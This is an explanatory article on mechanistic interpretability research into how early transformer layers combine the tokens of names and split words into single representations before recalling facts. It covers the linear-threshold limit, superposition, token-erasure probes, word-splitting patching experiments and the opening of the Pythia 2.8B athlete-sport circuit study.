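# How Early Transformer Layers Turn Multi-Token Names into Facts: Token Combination, Hashing and Lookup

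## Why a name made of several tokens is hard to look up

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the text before it. A token is a piece of text such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. After the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", a large enough model puts most of its probability on "basketball". Researchers call this factual recall. The model learns the fact by training on a large body of text, which adjusts the network's numerical parameters, often billions of them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out a network's internal computation in detail, have put a lot of effort into finding where in those parameters such facts are stored.

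A model's embedding table typically stores one learned vector for each of about 50,000 tokens. "Michael Jordan" is two tokens, so the table has no vector for him. Neither token identifies him on its own, because Michael is also the first name of the swimmer Michael Phelps and Jordan is also a country. A table of token pairs would be too large, since 50,000 tokens make 2.5 billion ordered pairs. The model therefore has to combine the two tokens by computation before it can retrieve anything about him.

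### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Nearly all large language models are transformers, stacks of layers with the same structure and different parameters. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out the standard description. Each token first becomes a vector, its embedding, which is a row of a learned matrix. From then on the model keeps one running vector per token position, and each layer adds to it twice, once from an attention block and once from a multilayer perceptron (MLP). For position $i$ and layer $l$, leaving out a normalisation step,

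$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i^{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^l(x_1^{l-1},\dots,x_i^{l-1}), \qquad x_i^{l} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + \mathrm{MLP}^l(x_i^{\text{mid}}).$$

The running vector is called the residual stream. The term and the idea owe much to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), whose *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. A component in any layer "reads" from the stream by taking a linear projection of it and "writes" to it by adding its output. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a formal proposition that components can therefore communicate across layers and positions only through the stream. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

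Attention moves information between positions. An attention block consists of several heads, and each head computes, for position $i$, a weighted sum over that position and all earlier ones:

$$\mathrm{head}(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}.$$

The weights $a_{ij}$ are positive, sum to one, and depend on how well the vectors at $i$ and $j$ match under another learned matrix. $W_{OV}$ determines what the head copies and in what form. Because $j \le i$, the vector at "Michael" can never contain information from "Jordan", which comes later, so the earliest place where the two can be combined is the "Jordan" position. That position also receives nothing from the later words "plays the sport of", so whatever the model computes about the man there can't depend on the question.

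The MLP works on each position separately. It has many hidden units, called neurons, usually about four times as many as the stream has dimensions. Its output is a sum over them:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_{u} g(w_u \cdot x + b_u)\, v_u.$$

Neuron $u$ has an input vector $w_u$ and an output vector $v_u$. The dot product $w_u \cdot x$ measures how far the stream points along the input vector, $b_u$ shifts the result up or down, and $g$ is a fixed non-linear function. The simplest choice for $g$ is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Many models use GELU, a smoother curve with a similar shape. The output of $g$ is the neuron's activation, and the neuron adds $v_u$ multiplied by this activation to the stream. Ferrando and colleagues describe an older interpretation of the formula in which the MLP is a memory. The input vectors are keys that detect patterns,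 and the output vectors are the values retrieved when a key matches.

Much of the evidence on names comes from Pythia 2.8B, an openly available model with a 2,560-dimensional residual stream. Its layers differ slightly from the formula above because attention and the MLP run in parallel, so the MLP receives the stream as it was before that layer's attention. The first layer's MLP therefore receives only the token embedding, and it acts as a second embedding table.

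### What a sum of two name vectors cannot do

Suppose an attention head at "Jordan" puts a fixed weight on "Michael". What it adds is then a linear function of the vector at "Michael", and the stream at "Jordan" becomes a sum,

$$x_{\text{Michael Jordan}} = a_{\text{Michael}} + b_{\text{Jordan}},$$

with one table of vectors $a$ for first names and another table $b$ for surnames. The two tables differ, so "Duncan" as a first name and "Duncan" as a surname do not collide. This is close to what happens in at least one real model. Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, in a series of posts from December 2023 on how Pythia 2.8B recalls athletes' sports, replaced the model's first two layers with a literal sum of this kind for two-token names and lost only a little accuracy.

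The team illustrated the trouble with a sum by way of two basketball players, Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan. Exchange their surnames and the same four tokens spell Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan, names that give no reason to expect basketball. Any linear function $f$ of the summed vectors satisfies

$$f(\text{Michael Jordan}) + f(\text{Tim Duncan}) = f(\text{Michael Duncan}) + f(\text{Tim Jordan}),$$

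because each side expands to the same four terms, $f(a_{\text{Michael}}) + f(a_{\text{Tim}}) + f(b_{\text{Jordan}}) + f(b_{\text{Duncan}})$, in a different order.

Suppose a single neuron reads the sum, and let $z = w \cdot x + c$ be its value before the non-linear function, where $c$ is a constant. The identity also holds for $z$, because $c$ is added twice on each side. To pick out basketball players, $z$ must be above some threshold $\theta$ for both real players and at or below $\theta$ for both recombined names. The left side would then be greater than $2\theta$ and the right side at most $2\theta$. The two sides are equal, so no choice of $w$ and $c$ meets both conditions. For example, if $z$ is 1.4 for Michael Jordan and 1.2 for Tim Duncan, its values for the recombined names add up to 2.6, so at least one of them is 1.3 or more, which is higher than the value for Tim Duncan. Geometrically,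 the four names are the corners of a parallelogram with the real players at opposite corners, and no straight cut can separate one diagonal pair from the other. This is the exclusive-or pattern, the textbook example of a function that a single linear threshold unit cannot compute.

The neuron's non-linear function does not solve this problem. ReLU and GELU both increase steadily once their input is positive, so requiring an activation above some positive level is the same as requiring $z$ to be above some threshold. Adding linear steps before the neuron would not help either, since a chain of linear maps is itself linear. Something non-linear has to act on the two tokens together before a neuron can respond to "basketball player" as such. The attention weights could in principle provide this non-linearity, since they depend on both tokens, but in Pythia they seem not to. When Google DeepMind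 froze them at their average values for two-token athletes, accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that the MLPs provide it instead.

The argument does depend on the kind of neuron. Many newer models have gated MLPs, which *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) writes as

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{down}}^{\top}\big(\sigma(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot W_{\text{up}}\,x\big),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. A gated neuron takes two linear readings of the stream and multiplies them, after passing one through $\sigma$. A product of two sums contains cross terms between first name and surname, and these break the identity. Let Michael and Jordan each contribute $+1$ to both readings, and Tim and Duncan $-1$. The readings are then 2 for Michael Jordan, $-2$ for Tim Duncan and 0 for both recombined names. With the common choice $\sigma(s) = s/(1+e^{-s})$, the activations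 come to about 3.5, 0.48, 0 and 0, so a single gated neuron can separate these four names, if lopsidedly. Whether trained models exploit this for names is a separate matter, but results on Pythia's plain neurons do not transfer automatically to models with gated ones.

### One neuron per person, and why that is expensive

A single ReLU neuron can still pick out one person. *How might LLMs store facts* (Sanderson and Sun, 2024), a lesson for general readers, supposes that the stream has one direction for "first name Michael" and another, nearly perpendicular, for "surname Jordan", and that the vector for the full name has a dot product of 1 with each. If the neuron's input vector is the sum of the two directions and its shift is $-1$, Michael Jordan gives $1 + 1 - 1 = 1$. Michael Phelps and Alexis Jordan give 0, and anyone with neither name gives $-1$. ReLU leaves the 1 unchanged and turns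 the other values into 0, so the neuron acts as an AND gate on the two tokens. Its output vector can be the "basketball" direction, or the sum of that direction with "Chicago Bulls", "number 23" and other facts about him. A second neuron can detect Tim Duncan in the same way, and the recombined names, Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan, activate neither neuron.

Giving each person a separate neuron would take many parameters. In GPT-3, the residual stream has 12,288 dimensions, so a neuron's two vectors have about 24,600 parameters. The model has 96 layers with just under 50,000 neurons each, or about 4.7 million in all. Only some of these could be used for people, because the MLPs also handle places, films, companies, grammar and many other things. Trained models appear to use far fewer parameters per fact. *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (2026), a post by Stanford's Hazy Research group, cites earlier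 findings that language models store $F$ facts in a number of parameters proportional to about $F \log F$, near the theoretical minimum. One neuron can store many facts about a person, so the comparison is loose, but using a whole neuron for each little-known person would be hard to reconcile with that rate.

The likely solution is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has neurons or dimensions by letting the features overlap. A space of $n$ dimensions can hold only $n$ directions at exact right angles. If the angles can be anywhere between 85 and 95 degrees, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with $n$, though this growth becomes noticeable only in large spaces. Sanderson and Sun correct a demonstration in the original video, which seemed to fit 10,000 vectors into 100 dimensions at angles between 89 and 91 degrees because of an error in the code.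 They also relay a viewer's estimate that 12,288 dimensions can hold well over 40 billion directions at 85 degrees.

Superposition causes interference because the feature directions are not quite perpendicular. Two directions 85 degrees apart have a cosine of 0.087, so a reading of one picks up roughly 9 per cent of whatever the other carries. This does little harm when few features are active at once, and names suit the arrangement because a given token position rarely ends more than one name. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a study of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, notes that neurons typically perform many seemingly unrelated functions, and that superposition is thought to be part of the reason.

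The threshold argument still applies to each plain neuron that reads the raw sum, but a whole layer can get around it. Many neurons can each respond to a mixed collection of names, and their wrong responses can cancel when their outputs are added. The argument also doesn't apply to a neuron in a later layer, because that neuron reads what earlier MLPs have already computed from the name. Under the hash-and-lookup hypothesis, for instance, early MLPs turn each name into a code nearly unrelated to the code for any other name, and one later neuron could then respond to the names of all basketball players.

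### Probes, ablation and patching

If information about a person is spread over many neurons, looking at neurons one by one may show very little, so researchers rely on a few indirect tools. One is the linear probe, a linear classifier that predicts a property, such as an athlete's sport, from an activation vector. Google DeepMind trained such probes on 80 per cent of its athletes' names and tested them on the remaining 20 per cent. If a probe succeeds on names outside the training set, the property can be read linearly from the vector. The threshold argument also applies to probes, so a probe on the raw sum of two name vectors cannot classify all four of the names above correctly. It can do better than chance on a list of real athletes, because some surnames alone hint at a sport.

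A probe can find information that the model does not use, so experimenters test for use by intervening on the model. In ablation, they replace a component's output with zero or with its average over many inputs, then measure how much worse the model does. The average is often the fairer baseline, because many neurons have a typical activation far from zero, and setting them to zero puts the network in a state it never normally enters. In activation patching, they copy an activation from one run into another. In the athlete work, for example, they might copy one component's output from a run about the baseball player George Brett into a run about the basketball player Tim Duncan. If the prediction moves from basketball towards baseball, that component carries information about the sport. Lindsey and colleagues intervened in a related way on whole groups of features. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku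 a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California, the model's answer changed from Austin to Sacramento.

### Recognising, storing and delivering

To get from the tokens of "Michael Jordan" to the word "basketball", the model has to do several jobs, and a correct answer does not show which component did which. Recognition combines the tokens into an identity, so that the residual stream at the name's last position holds something specific to this person, different from what "Michael Smith" or "Keith Jordan" would produce. Storage is the association in the model's parameters between that identity and its attributes. Hazy Research defines a set of facts as a mapping from key vectors to value vectors, such as from "France" to "Paris". Delivery happens at the end of the prompt, where attention heads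 fetch the attribute the question asks for and the final matrix turns it into the next word.

Recognizing a name and recalling a fact about it can be separate processes. A review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes a circuit in which the model declines to answer by default, and features for known entities switch the refusal off. A name such as Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, may be familiar enough to trigger those features even though the model has not stored the fact in question, and the model may then confidently make up an answer. In Pythia 2.8B, Google DeepMind found that the MLP in layer 1 seemed to matter for whether later attention heads treat a name as an athlete's, but hardly at all for which sport they then retrieve.

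The distinction also affects how to interpret experiments on single neurons. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) report that activating a single early neuron in Qwen2.5-7B is often enough to make the model recall facts about a particular person whose name is not in the prompt. They call such neurons access points. A neuron could have this effect because its output vector contains the facts, or because it writes only the person's identity and the MLPs in later layers supply the facts.

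## How early layers join tokens into one representation

Before a model can recall anything about a person, its layers have to combine the tokens of the name into a representation of that person. Researchers call this process detokenization, and they use the term for ordinary words as well as names. A tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, usually keeps frequent words whole and breaks rarer ones into pieces, many of which mean nothing alone. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson et al., 2024) gives the example of "northeastern". Llama 2 7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, receives this word as "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which contains "north" or "east".

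*Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) traces the term "detokenization" to a 2022 study by Elhage and colleagues. That study found early-layer neurons that activate at the last piece of a split word, such as "arian" after "Libert", and others that activate at the end of famous people's names or compound words. The models it studied had an unusual activation function, meant to make single neurons easier to interpret. Elhage's group had learned almost nothing about early neurons in ordinary models.

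*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) studied seven ordinary models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers trained linear probes to detect more than 100 properties, including the presence of particular compound words, using at most $k$ neurons of a layer. With $k = 1$, a probe succeeds only if one neuron tracks the property by itself, and raising $k$ shows how many neurons the model spreads it over. Many early neurons responded to large collections of unrelated n-grams, which are short sequences of tokens. One neuron activated on six unrelated sequences. Such a neuron can't identify a sequence alone, but a small group of them can if each sequence activates a different group. Statistics of the weights suggested that the first quarter of the MLP layers contain much more superposition than the rest.

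### What builds up at the last token of a name

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) measured what the residual stream holds at the last token of a whole name after each layer. They tested GPT-2 (48 layers, 1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (28 layers, 6 billion parameters) on about 1,200 prompts each, such as "Beats Music is owned by", keeping only prompts that the model completes correctly. They interpreted vectors from the middle of the network by applying the model's final matrix to them, as if no layers remained, and taking the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For "Joe Montana", the top 50 at layer 22 of GPT-J included "football", "NFL" and "quarterback".

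They turned this into a number, the attributes rate. For a subject $s$, let $T_{50}$ be the 50 top tokens and $A_s$ the set of tokens, minus the common ones, in Wikipedia paragraphs about $s$. Then

$$\text{attributes rate}(s) = \frac{|T_{50} \cap A_s|}{50}.$$

At the last token of the name, the rate climbed through the layers to nearly 50 per cent, well above the rate at other positions. Little of this comes from the embedding table. Averaging the name's token embeddings gave a rate of 4.1 per cent in GPT-2 and 11.5 per cent in GPT-J. To find the source of the rest, Geva and colleagues zeroed the outputs of ten consecutive layers at that position, separately for MLPs and attention. In GPT-2, removing early MLP outputs cut the rate at layer 40 by about 88 per cent on average, while removing attention outputs cut it by less than 30 per cent.

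The small effect of attention is surprising because only attention can carry information about "Joe" to the stream at "Montana". If attention adds nothing there for the first ten layers, the MLPs in those layers process "Montana" without the first name. Later attention layers may make up for the loss. The last token alone may also bring up many related words. The attributes rate counts any word from the right Wikipedia paragraphs, so it is a loose test of whether the model has identified the person. It also depends on applying the final matrix to vectors that later layers would normally change, and this approximation is worst in early layers. Geva and colleagues doubt that this explains the rise, since the rate is low for the embeddings and still increases in the last few layers, where the approximation is better.

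The attribute that a prompt asks for is usually not the top-ranked token at the name's last position. Its average rank there was about 1,000 among some 50,000 tokens in cases where attention heads later moved it to the end of the prompt. The early MLPs had built a broad mixture of associations in the name's representation, and the later heads depend on that mixture. When Geva and colleagues gave those heads an early-layer version of the representation, the share of prompts on which they extracted the answer fell by as much as half.

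### How the separate tokens fade

While attributes accumulate, the original tokens become harder to recover. Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B to predict the current token or a nearby one from the stream at a given position, with a separate probe for each layer and each offset. At most positions, the probes stay fairly accurate in deeper layers. At the last token of a known entity, such as "Wars" in "Star Wars", accuracy for both the current and the preceding tokens fell sharply within the early layers. This did not happen at the first and middle tokens of a name. Accuracy also fell sharply at the last token of ordinary Wikipedia words that were split into several tokens, so the models may process names and split words in similar ways.

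From this pattern Feucht and colleagues built a score for how strongly a model treats a sequence as one unit. For a sequence of $n$ tokens from position $p$ to position $q$,

$$\psi_{p,q} = \frac{\delta(q,0) + \sum_{t=p}^{q}\big[s(t,-1)\,\delta(t,-1) + s(t,-2)\,\delta(t,-2)\big]}{2n+1}.$$

Here $\delta(t,i)$ is the drop, between layer 1 and layer 9, in the probability that the probe at position $t$ gives to the true token at position $t+i$. The sign $s(t,i)$ is $+1$ if that token lies inside the sequence and $-1$ if it lies before it. A sequence scores highly if the probabilities of its own tokens fall and those of the tokens before it do not. In 500 Wikipedia articles, the method picked out about 1,800 sequences for Llama 2 7B, including "North Dakota" and "Czech Republic". About 45 per cent of these were words split into several tokens or named entities, but the method found under 2 per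 cent of all such items in the text. For Llama 3 8B, whose vocabulary is four times as large, only 5 per cent of the sequences were words or entities, and many of the others were longer phrases such as "gold medalists". The score is too unreliable to list what a model knows, but the drop in probe accuracy it is based on is clear in both models.

"Erasure" may be too strong a word for that drop. A failed linear probe shows that the token has no fixed linear trace in the stream, but the information could persist in another form. *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) suggests that it does. They ran Llama 2 7B on words that its tokenizer splits, copied the vector at the last piece, and inserted it as a single input in a new prompt that asked the model to repeat the word twice. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model produced all the original pieces in 64 per cent of cases,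 which would be very unlikely if the vector no longer determined the spelling. The stream probably stops carrying "Star" and "Wars" as two separate directions and carries one code for the pair. Part of the loss could also come from neurons that detect a token and write a vector that cancels the token's own contribution, as some early neurons in OPT models seem to do.

Kaplan and colleagues conclude that most words become decodable at their last piece after three to five layers, though some need up to 15. The depth depends on the decoding method. In another test, they split single-token words into pieces and checked whether the residual stream at the last piece was closest to the word's own row in the embedding table. The match became common only from about layer 8 and peaked at over 80 per cent at layer 15. This test is stricter, because a vector might represent a word well without resembling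 its embedding. For 22.6 per cent of the naturally split words, the model could not repeat the word from the vector at any layer. Kaplan and colleagues suspect that the model's internal vocabulary lacks these words. The procedure itself could also fail, since it feeds in a mid-layer vector where the model normally receives an embedding.

They also tested which components supply the word. In one experiment they split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing", and found that the MLP output at "ing" decoded to the full word in about 5 per cent of layers. Removing those outputs lowered the decoding rate from 85 to 18 per cent, while removing the same number at random changed little. This test is somewhat circular, because it removes outputs for resembling the word and then checks whether the result resembles the word. A second experiment avoids the problem by testing whether the model can recall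 a fact. With country names split into two pieces, the model gave the right capital 88 per cent of the time. Removing random MLP outputs lowered this to 74 per cent, and removing those that decode to the country's name lowered it to 41 per cent.

### Which tokens attention gathers

The MLPs can combine only what attention has brought to the last position, so attention has to find the right partner tokens first. Kamoda and colleagues showed that part of this can be read from a model's weights without running the model on any text. They studied the first layer of the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers. In GPT-2 the vector entering that layer is the sum of a token embedding and a position embedding, and the score with which one position attends to another expands into six terms. The term that involves only the two tokens is

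$$T_{ij} = \frac{e_i\, W\, e_j^{\top}}{\sigma_i \sigma_j},$$

where $e_i$ is the embedding of the current token, $e_j$ that of an earlier token, $W$ a matrix from the head's weights, and $\sigma_i$ and $\sigma_j$ normalising factors. For each choice of current token they ranked all 50,257 possible partners. When the current token is "Jackson", head 7 gives its highest scores to "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael". When it is "iens", the top two are "sap" and "Al", which complete "sapiens" and "Aliens". To check this beyond examples, they measured how well the scores separate pairs that are frequent in web text from the rest. A value of 0.5 means chance and 1 means perfect separation, and head 7 averaged 0.88. Head 1 managed only 0.40, because it mainly attends to copies of the current token.

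Together, the terms that involve position concentrate attention on the last few tokens. One increases steadily towards the current position, and another rises and falls like a wave.

Head 7's preference for "Michael" before "Jackson" depends on the pair, so attention in GPT-2 might supply some of the non-linearity needed for names, although we can't tell from the weights alone whether later layers use it. Kamoda and colleagues also note that a word with its own token doesn't need to be joined to another token, and that their analysis doesn't explain how the model avoids attending to one anyway. Kaplan and colleagues did find a difference in the attention weights of Llama 2 7B. In the first two or three layers, the last piece of a two-token word attends to the preceding piece much more than a whole-word token attends to the word before it. In later layers, the last piece attends to the preceding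 piece less than a whole-word token attends to the word before it.

If early layers mostly join nearby tokens, removing the distant context should barely change their output. Google DeepMind tested this on general text, taking the residual stream at a token in a long passage and comparing it with the stream when the model received only the last few tokens. The comparison was a cosine similarity, after subtracting the average stream $\mu$ over all tokens, because all the vectors share a large common part:

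$$\cos\!\left(x^{\text{full}} - \mu,\; x^{\text{short}} - \mu\right).$$

With five tokens of context, the similarity was high but below 1 in the early layers, then fell gradually until about layer 10, where it levelled off. Even with ten tokens, it was not usually close to 1. The team calls this a soft specialisation. As a rule of thumb, they square the similarity, so 0.9 means the two vectors share about 81 per cent of their content.

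The nearest tokens contribute to the representation early. Early vectors could also be similar simply because each layer adds only a little and the current token dominates. But when the context was cut to the current token alone, similarity was much lower, even directly after layer 0. The claim that the model doesn't use distant context until later layers has weaker support. The curves fall most steeply in the first ten layers, so distant tokens must make most of their difference there. The experiment shows that early streams depend mainly on nearby tokens, but it doesn't rule out a good deal of long-range attention in the same layers.

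After layer 0, with ten tokens of context, similarity was extremely high for word-like tokens, which include fragments of longer words. It was lower for common words such as "the" and "of", and much lower for punctuation. The team guesses that the model has to join fragments before it can do anything else with them, whereas a common word or a comma already has a clear meaning, so the model can use it straight away for other purposes, such as summarising a clause. Earlier in the same series, the team found that putting "Mr" before "Michael Jordan" hardly changed the stream at "Jordan".

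### Splitting words on purpose

None of these experiments separates what attention contributes from what the MLP contributes. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) tries to do this. Busigin and Pinter collected 8,933 English words that Llama 2 7B's tokenizer represents as one token, and gave the model each word twice, once whole and once in pieces, with the whole-word run as the reference. They measured canonicity, the cosine similarity between the residual stream at the last piece and the stream at the single token, both taken after layer 30 (counting layers from 0 to 31). They chose this layer because the final one reshapes the stream to predict the next word.

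The canonicity score tracks the model's predictions. The fifth of split words with the highest scores gave the same most likely next token as the whole word 78 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for the lowest fifth. Where the word is split matters a lot. After "ad" and "vanced", the model's predictions were almost the same as after "advanced". After "advance" and "d", it predicted "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" had begun "draft" or "diet".

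They then paired a split that works with one that fails, so that the two share one piece. "Po" plus "or" scores 0.91 for "poor", while "err" plus "or" scores only 0.48 for "error". The second piece is the same in both, so any difference at that position has to come from the first piece by way of attention. In the other kind of pair the first piece is the same: "fo" plus "lder" scores 0.94 for "folder", and "fo" plus "od" scores 0.51 for "food". There were more than 6,000 pairs of each kind. In each pair they copied one component's output from the successful run into the failed run, and measured how far the result moved towards the successful word. If $c$ is the similarity to that word's reference, the share of the gap that a patch closes is

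$$\frac{c_{\text{patched}} - c_{\text{failed}}}{c_{\text{successful}} - c_{\text{failed}}}.$$

The unpatched values averaged about 0.43 and 0.95, so closing half the gap means a similarity of around 0.7.

For pairs with different first pieces, copying the attention output of layer 1 at the last position closed 53 per cent of the gap, more than any other single component. The best MLP, in layer 2, closed 28 per cent. For pairs with different second pieces, the layer 1 MLP closed 53 per cent. The layer 1 attention output closed only 1 per cent, which makes sense because attention mostly copies from the first piece, and that piece is the same in both runs. The percentages for the two kinds of pairs come from different sets of words, so they are not shares of one total.

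To check that the attention result reflects detokenization, Busigin and Pinter patched the same attention output between ordinary two-word sequences, such as "the cat" and "a cat". On a measure that applies to both cases, the patch closed 50.8 per cent of the gap for split words but only 6.2 per cent for these sequences. They also tested whether patching changed the model's predictions. In the failed runs with a different first piece, the model's top next token matched its top next token for the intended word 3.5 per cent of the time. Patching in the attention output from the intended word raised this to 27.6 per cent, while an output from an unrelated word left it at 3.9 per cent.

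The signal from attention is small and specific to the first piece. Three of the layer's heads supply most of it, and together they close 39 per cent of the gap. Their effect comes from what they copy from the first piece. Patching the attention weights made almost no difference, which agrees with the freezing experiment in Pythia. The vectors these heads write align only weakly with the embedding of the complete word, with an average cosine of 0.053, so the representation of the word has not yet formed at this point.

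Busigin and Pinter conclude that the MLP composes the word from the attention signal and the local piece, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for attention's role. When the second pieces differ, the MLP outputs differ partly because the MLP processes "lder" in one run and "od" in the other, so copying its output brings over anything it writes about "lder" alone as well as anything it writes about "fo" and "lder" together. A later layer could do some of the combining. A useful control would have been to copy the MLP output from a run with the same second piece but a different first piece. Removing the layer 1 MLP's output lowers canonicity from 0.95 to 0.78, the largest such effect in the network, with layer 0 close behind. The early MLPs therefore clearly matter, but exactly where the two pieces become one word is less certain.

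### Whether a smooth response rules out a lookup

Busigin and Pinter multiplied the layer 1 MLP's output by a factor $\alpha$ between 0 and 4. Canonicity at the last position rose from 0.78 at $\alpha = 0$ to 0.95 at $\alpha = 1$ and then declined, with no threshold or step. They argue that this rules out the MLP being a key-value memory, at least one with discrete entries.

The argument does not work, because the multiplication happens after the MLP has finished. A lookup has its threshold on the input side, where a neuron's input vector either matches the stream or does not. Scaling the output leaves the match unchanged and only varies how much of the retrieved vector enters the stream. Let $r$ be the stream without the MLP's output and $m$ the vector that the MLP adds. Leaving out all later layers, the similarity to the complete word is

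$$C(\alpha) = \cos(r + \alpha m,\; r + m).$$

Suppose $m$ comes from a perfect lookup table that returns one fixed vector for the pair "po" and "or" and nothing for any other pair, and that this vector is perpendicular to $r$ and 0.8 times as long. Then $C$ is 0.78 at $\alpha = 0$, 0.96 at 0.5, 1 at 1, 0.94 at 2 and 0.83 at 4. This curve is smooth, starts at the measured value and peaks at $\alpha = 1$, and it does not depend on how the layer produced $m$. The same would be true of a model with a built-in table of vectors looked up by the last few tokens.

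The experiment does provide some evidence against a switch in which the MLP's output has no effect on later layers until it reaches a certain strength. This evidence is limited because the curve averages over many words. If the effect switched on at different strengths for different words, the average would still be a gradual slope.

A better test would vary the MLP's input by gradually blending the attention signal from "po" into the signal from "err" and recording each neuron's activation. Abrupt changes in a few neurons would suggest detectors for particular words. Gradual changes would be harder to interpret, because a table stored in superposition across many neurons can also respond gradually. The key-value account of MLPs allows partial matches, since activations vary by degrees. Kaplan and colleagues, whom Busigin and Pinter cite among the accounts they reject, call the model's internal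 vocabulary "soft". Kaplan and colleagues think several vectors combine to form a word, which the model may retrieve in more than one layer, and the scaling result is compatible with that view.

### Longer words and other models

Words split into more pieces take more layers to combine, but not in proportion. Busigin and Pinter took pairs of inputs that differ only in the first piece and patched the whole residual stream at the last position, one layer at a time. The patch closed 80 per cent of the gap by layer 2 for two-piece words and by layer 6 for six-piece words. Going from two to three pieces adds about three layers, and each further piece adds less than one. Information about the first piece travels through the middle positions. When they corrupted the stream at all the middle positions of a five-piece word, canonicity at the last position fell by as much as 21 per cent, compared with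 9 per cent for a three-piece word.

When the patching was repeated in twelve models from eight families, the last position in every model first gathered information from the first piece, and the MLPs then did their most word-specific processing in the same layers or just after. The number of layers this took varied widely and was associated with how each model represents token order. Older models such as GPT-2 add a learned vector for each absolute position. Rotary encoding (RoPE) rotates the vectors that determine attention weights, so that the match between two tokens depends on the distance between them. ALiBi subtracts from the attention score a penalty that grows with distance. The table gives the first layer, counting from 0, at which the patch closes 80 per cent of the gap.

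| Position encoding | Model | Two pieces | Four pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary | GPT-J 6B | 1 | 5 |
| Rotary | Llama 2 7B | 2 | 5 |
| Rotary | Gemma 2 2B | 2 | 5 |
| Rotary | Pythia 410M, 1B and 6.9B | 3 | 6 |
| ALiBi | BLOOM 7B1 | 5 | 17 |
| Learned absolute | GPT-Neo 1.3B | 5 | 11 |
| Learned absolute | GPT-2 Large | 7 | 15 |
| Learned absolute | GPT-2 XL | 7 | 17 |
| Learned absolute | OPT 1.3B | 7 | 11 |
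| Learned absolute | OPT 6.7B | 10 | 14 |

Size, training data, tokenizer and the MLP's activation function do not divide the models in this way. GPT-J and GPT-Neo, for example, share a tokenizer and a training corpus but are in different groups. Busigin and Pinter suggest that a head with access to relative position can pick out the previous token in a single step, while a model with absolute positions first has to work out which token that is. They did not test this explanation. The twelve existing models also differ in many ways, so a firm test would require training two models that differ only in position encoding.

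Kamoda and colleagues found heads in the first layer of GPT-2 Small that favour the right partner tokens, yet in GPT-2 Large and XL the residual stream after layer 1 closes only 2.3 per cent of the gap. The models differ in size, but attending from "iens" to "sap" seems far from enough to build a representation of "sapiens".

Whether a join succeeds can also be detected early. In Llama 2 7B, Busigin and Pinter averaged the residual stream after layer 2 over splits that the model joined successfully, subtracted the average over failed ones, and used the resulting direction as a probe. The probe ranked a successful split above a failed one 94 per cent of the time. Although it was fitted on isolated words, the same direction reached 91 per cent on different words in Wikipedia sentences.

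The study's main limit for names is that canonicity needs a single-token version of each word as its reference. This excludes every word that always takes several tokens, including rare words, technical terms and most full names. The method instead tests splits that the tokenizer would not normally produce, such as "po" and "or", where the model only has to arrive at a vector already in its embedding table. The table has no such vector for "Michael Jordan". The name also consists of two complete words, and in Busigin and Pinter's control experiment the model made little use of the layer 1 attention signal for two complete words, although "the cat" is not a name with its own meaning. Feucht and colleagues' probes suggest that names and split words go through similar changes, but similar outcomes are little evidence that the steps are the same. Testing those steps on names requires another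 measure of success, such as whether the model can still produce a fact about the person.

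## The athlete circuit in Pythia 2.8B

In December 2023, Neel Nanda, Senthooran Rajamanoharan, János Kramár and Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind published a study that tested recall of one such fact, an athlete's sport. They looked for the circuit that finds it, meaning a part of the network that is enough to do the task when the rest contributes nothing specific. They deliberately kept the task narrow by using only three sports, baseball, basketball and American football. Each sport is a single token and has about 500 names on average.

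Each prompt has two lines. The first is a worked example, "Fact: Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf", and the second stops before the answer, as in "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". Without the example, Pythia 2.8B gave a lot of weight to "his" or "her" as the next word. The team chose golf, which isn't one of the three possible answers, so that the example wouldn't favour any of them. They chose Pythia 2.8B because it was the smallest model that could do the task for a large number of athletes.

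The team built the dataset by taking several thousand athletes from Wikidata, a public database, and keeping the 1,500 for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50 per cent. The complete model therefore scores 100 per cent on the dataset. Every later percentage is a share of the names that the complete model gets right, so it does not measure how many athletes Pythia knows.

The team notes that the filter may also introduce a bias. If the model did not know 1,000 of the athletes and guessed among the three sports, it would be right about 333 times, and a filter that kept every correct answer would treat these 333 as known. The 50 per cent threshold removes many lucky guesses, because a model that is guessing should spread its probability over several words. But a model can also guess confidently from a hint in the surname, and so pass the threshold without having stored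 anything about the person. Such names make the circuit look better than it is, since the model can get them right without combining the tokens. The team did not estimate how many there are.

### A probe made from the model's own weights

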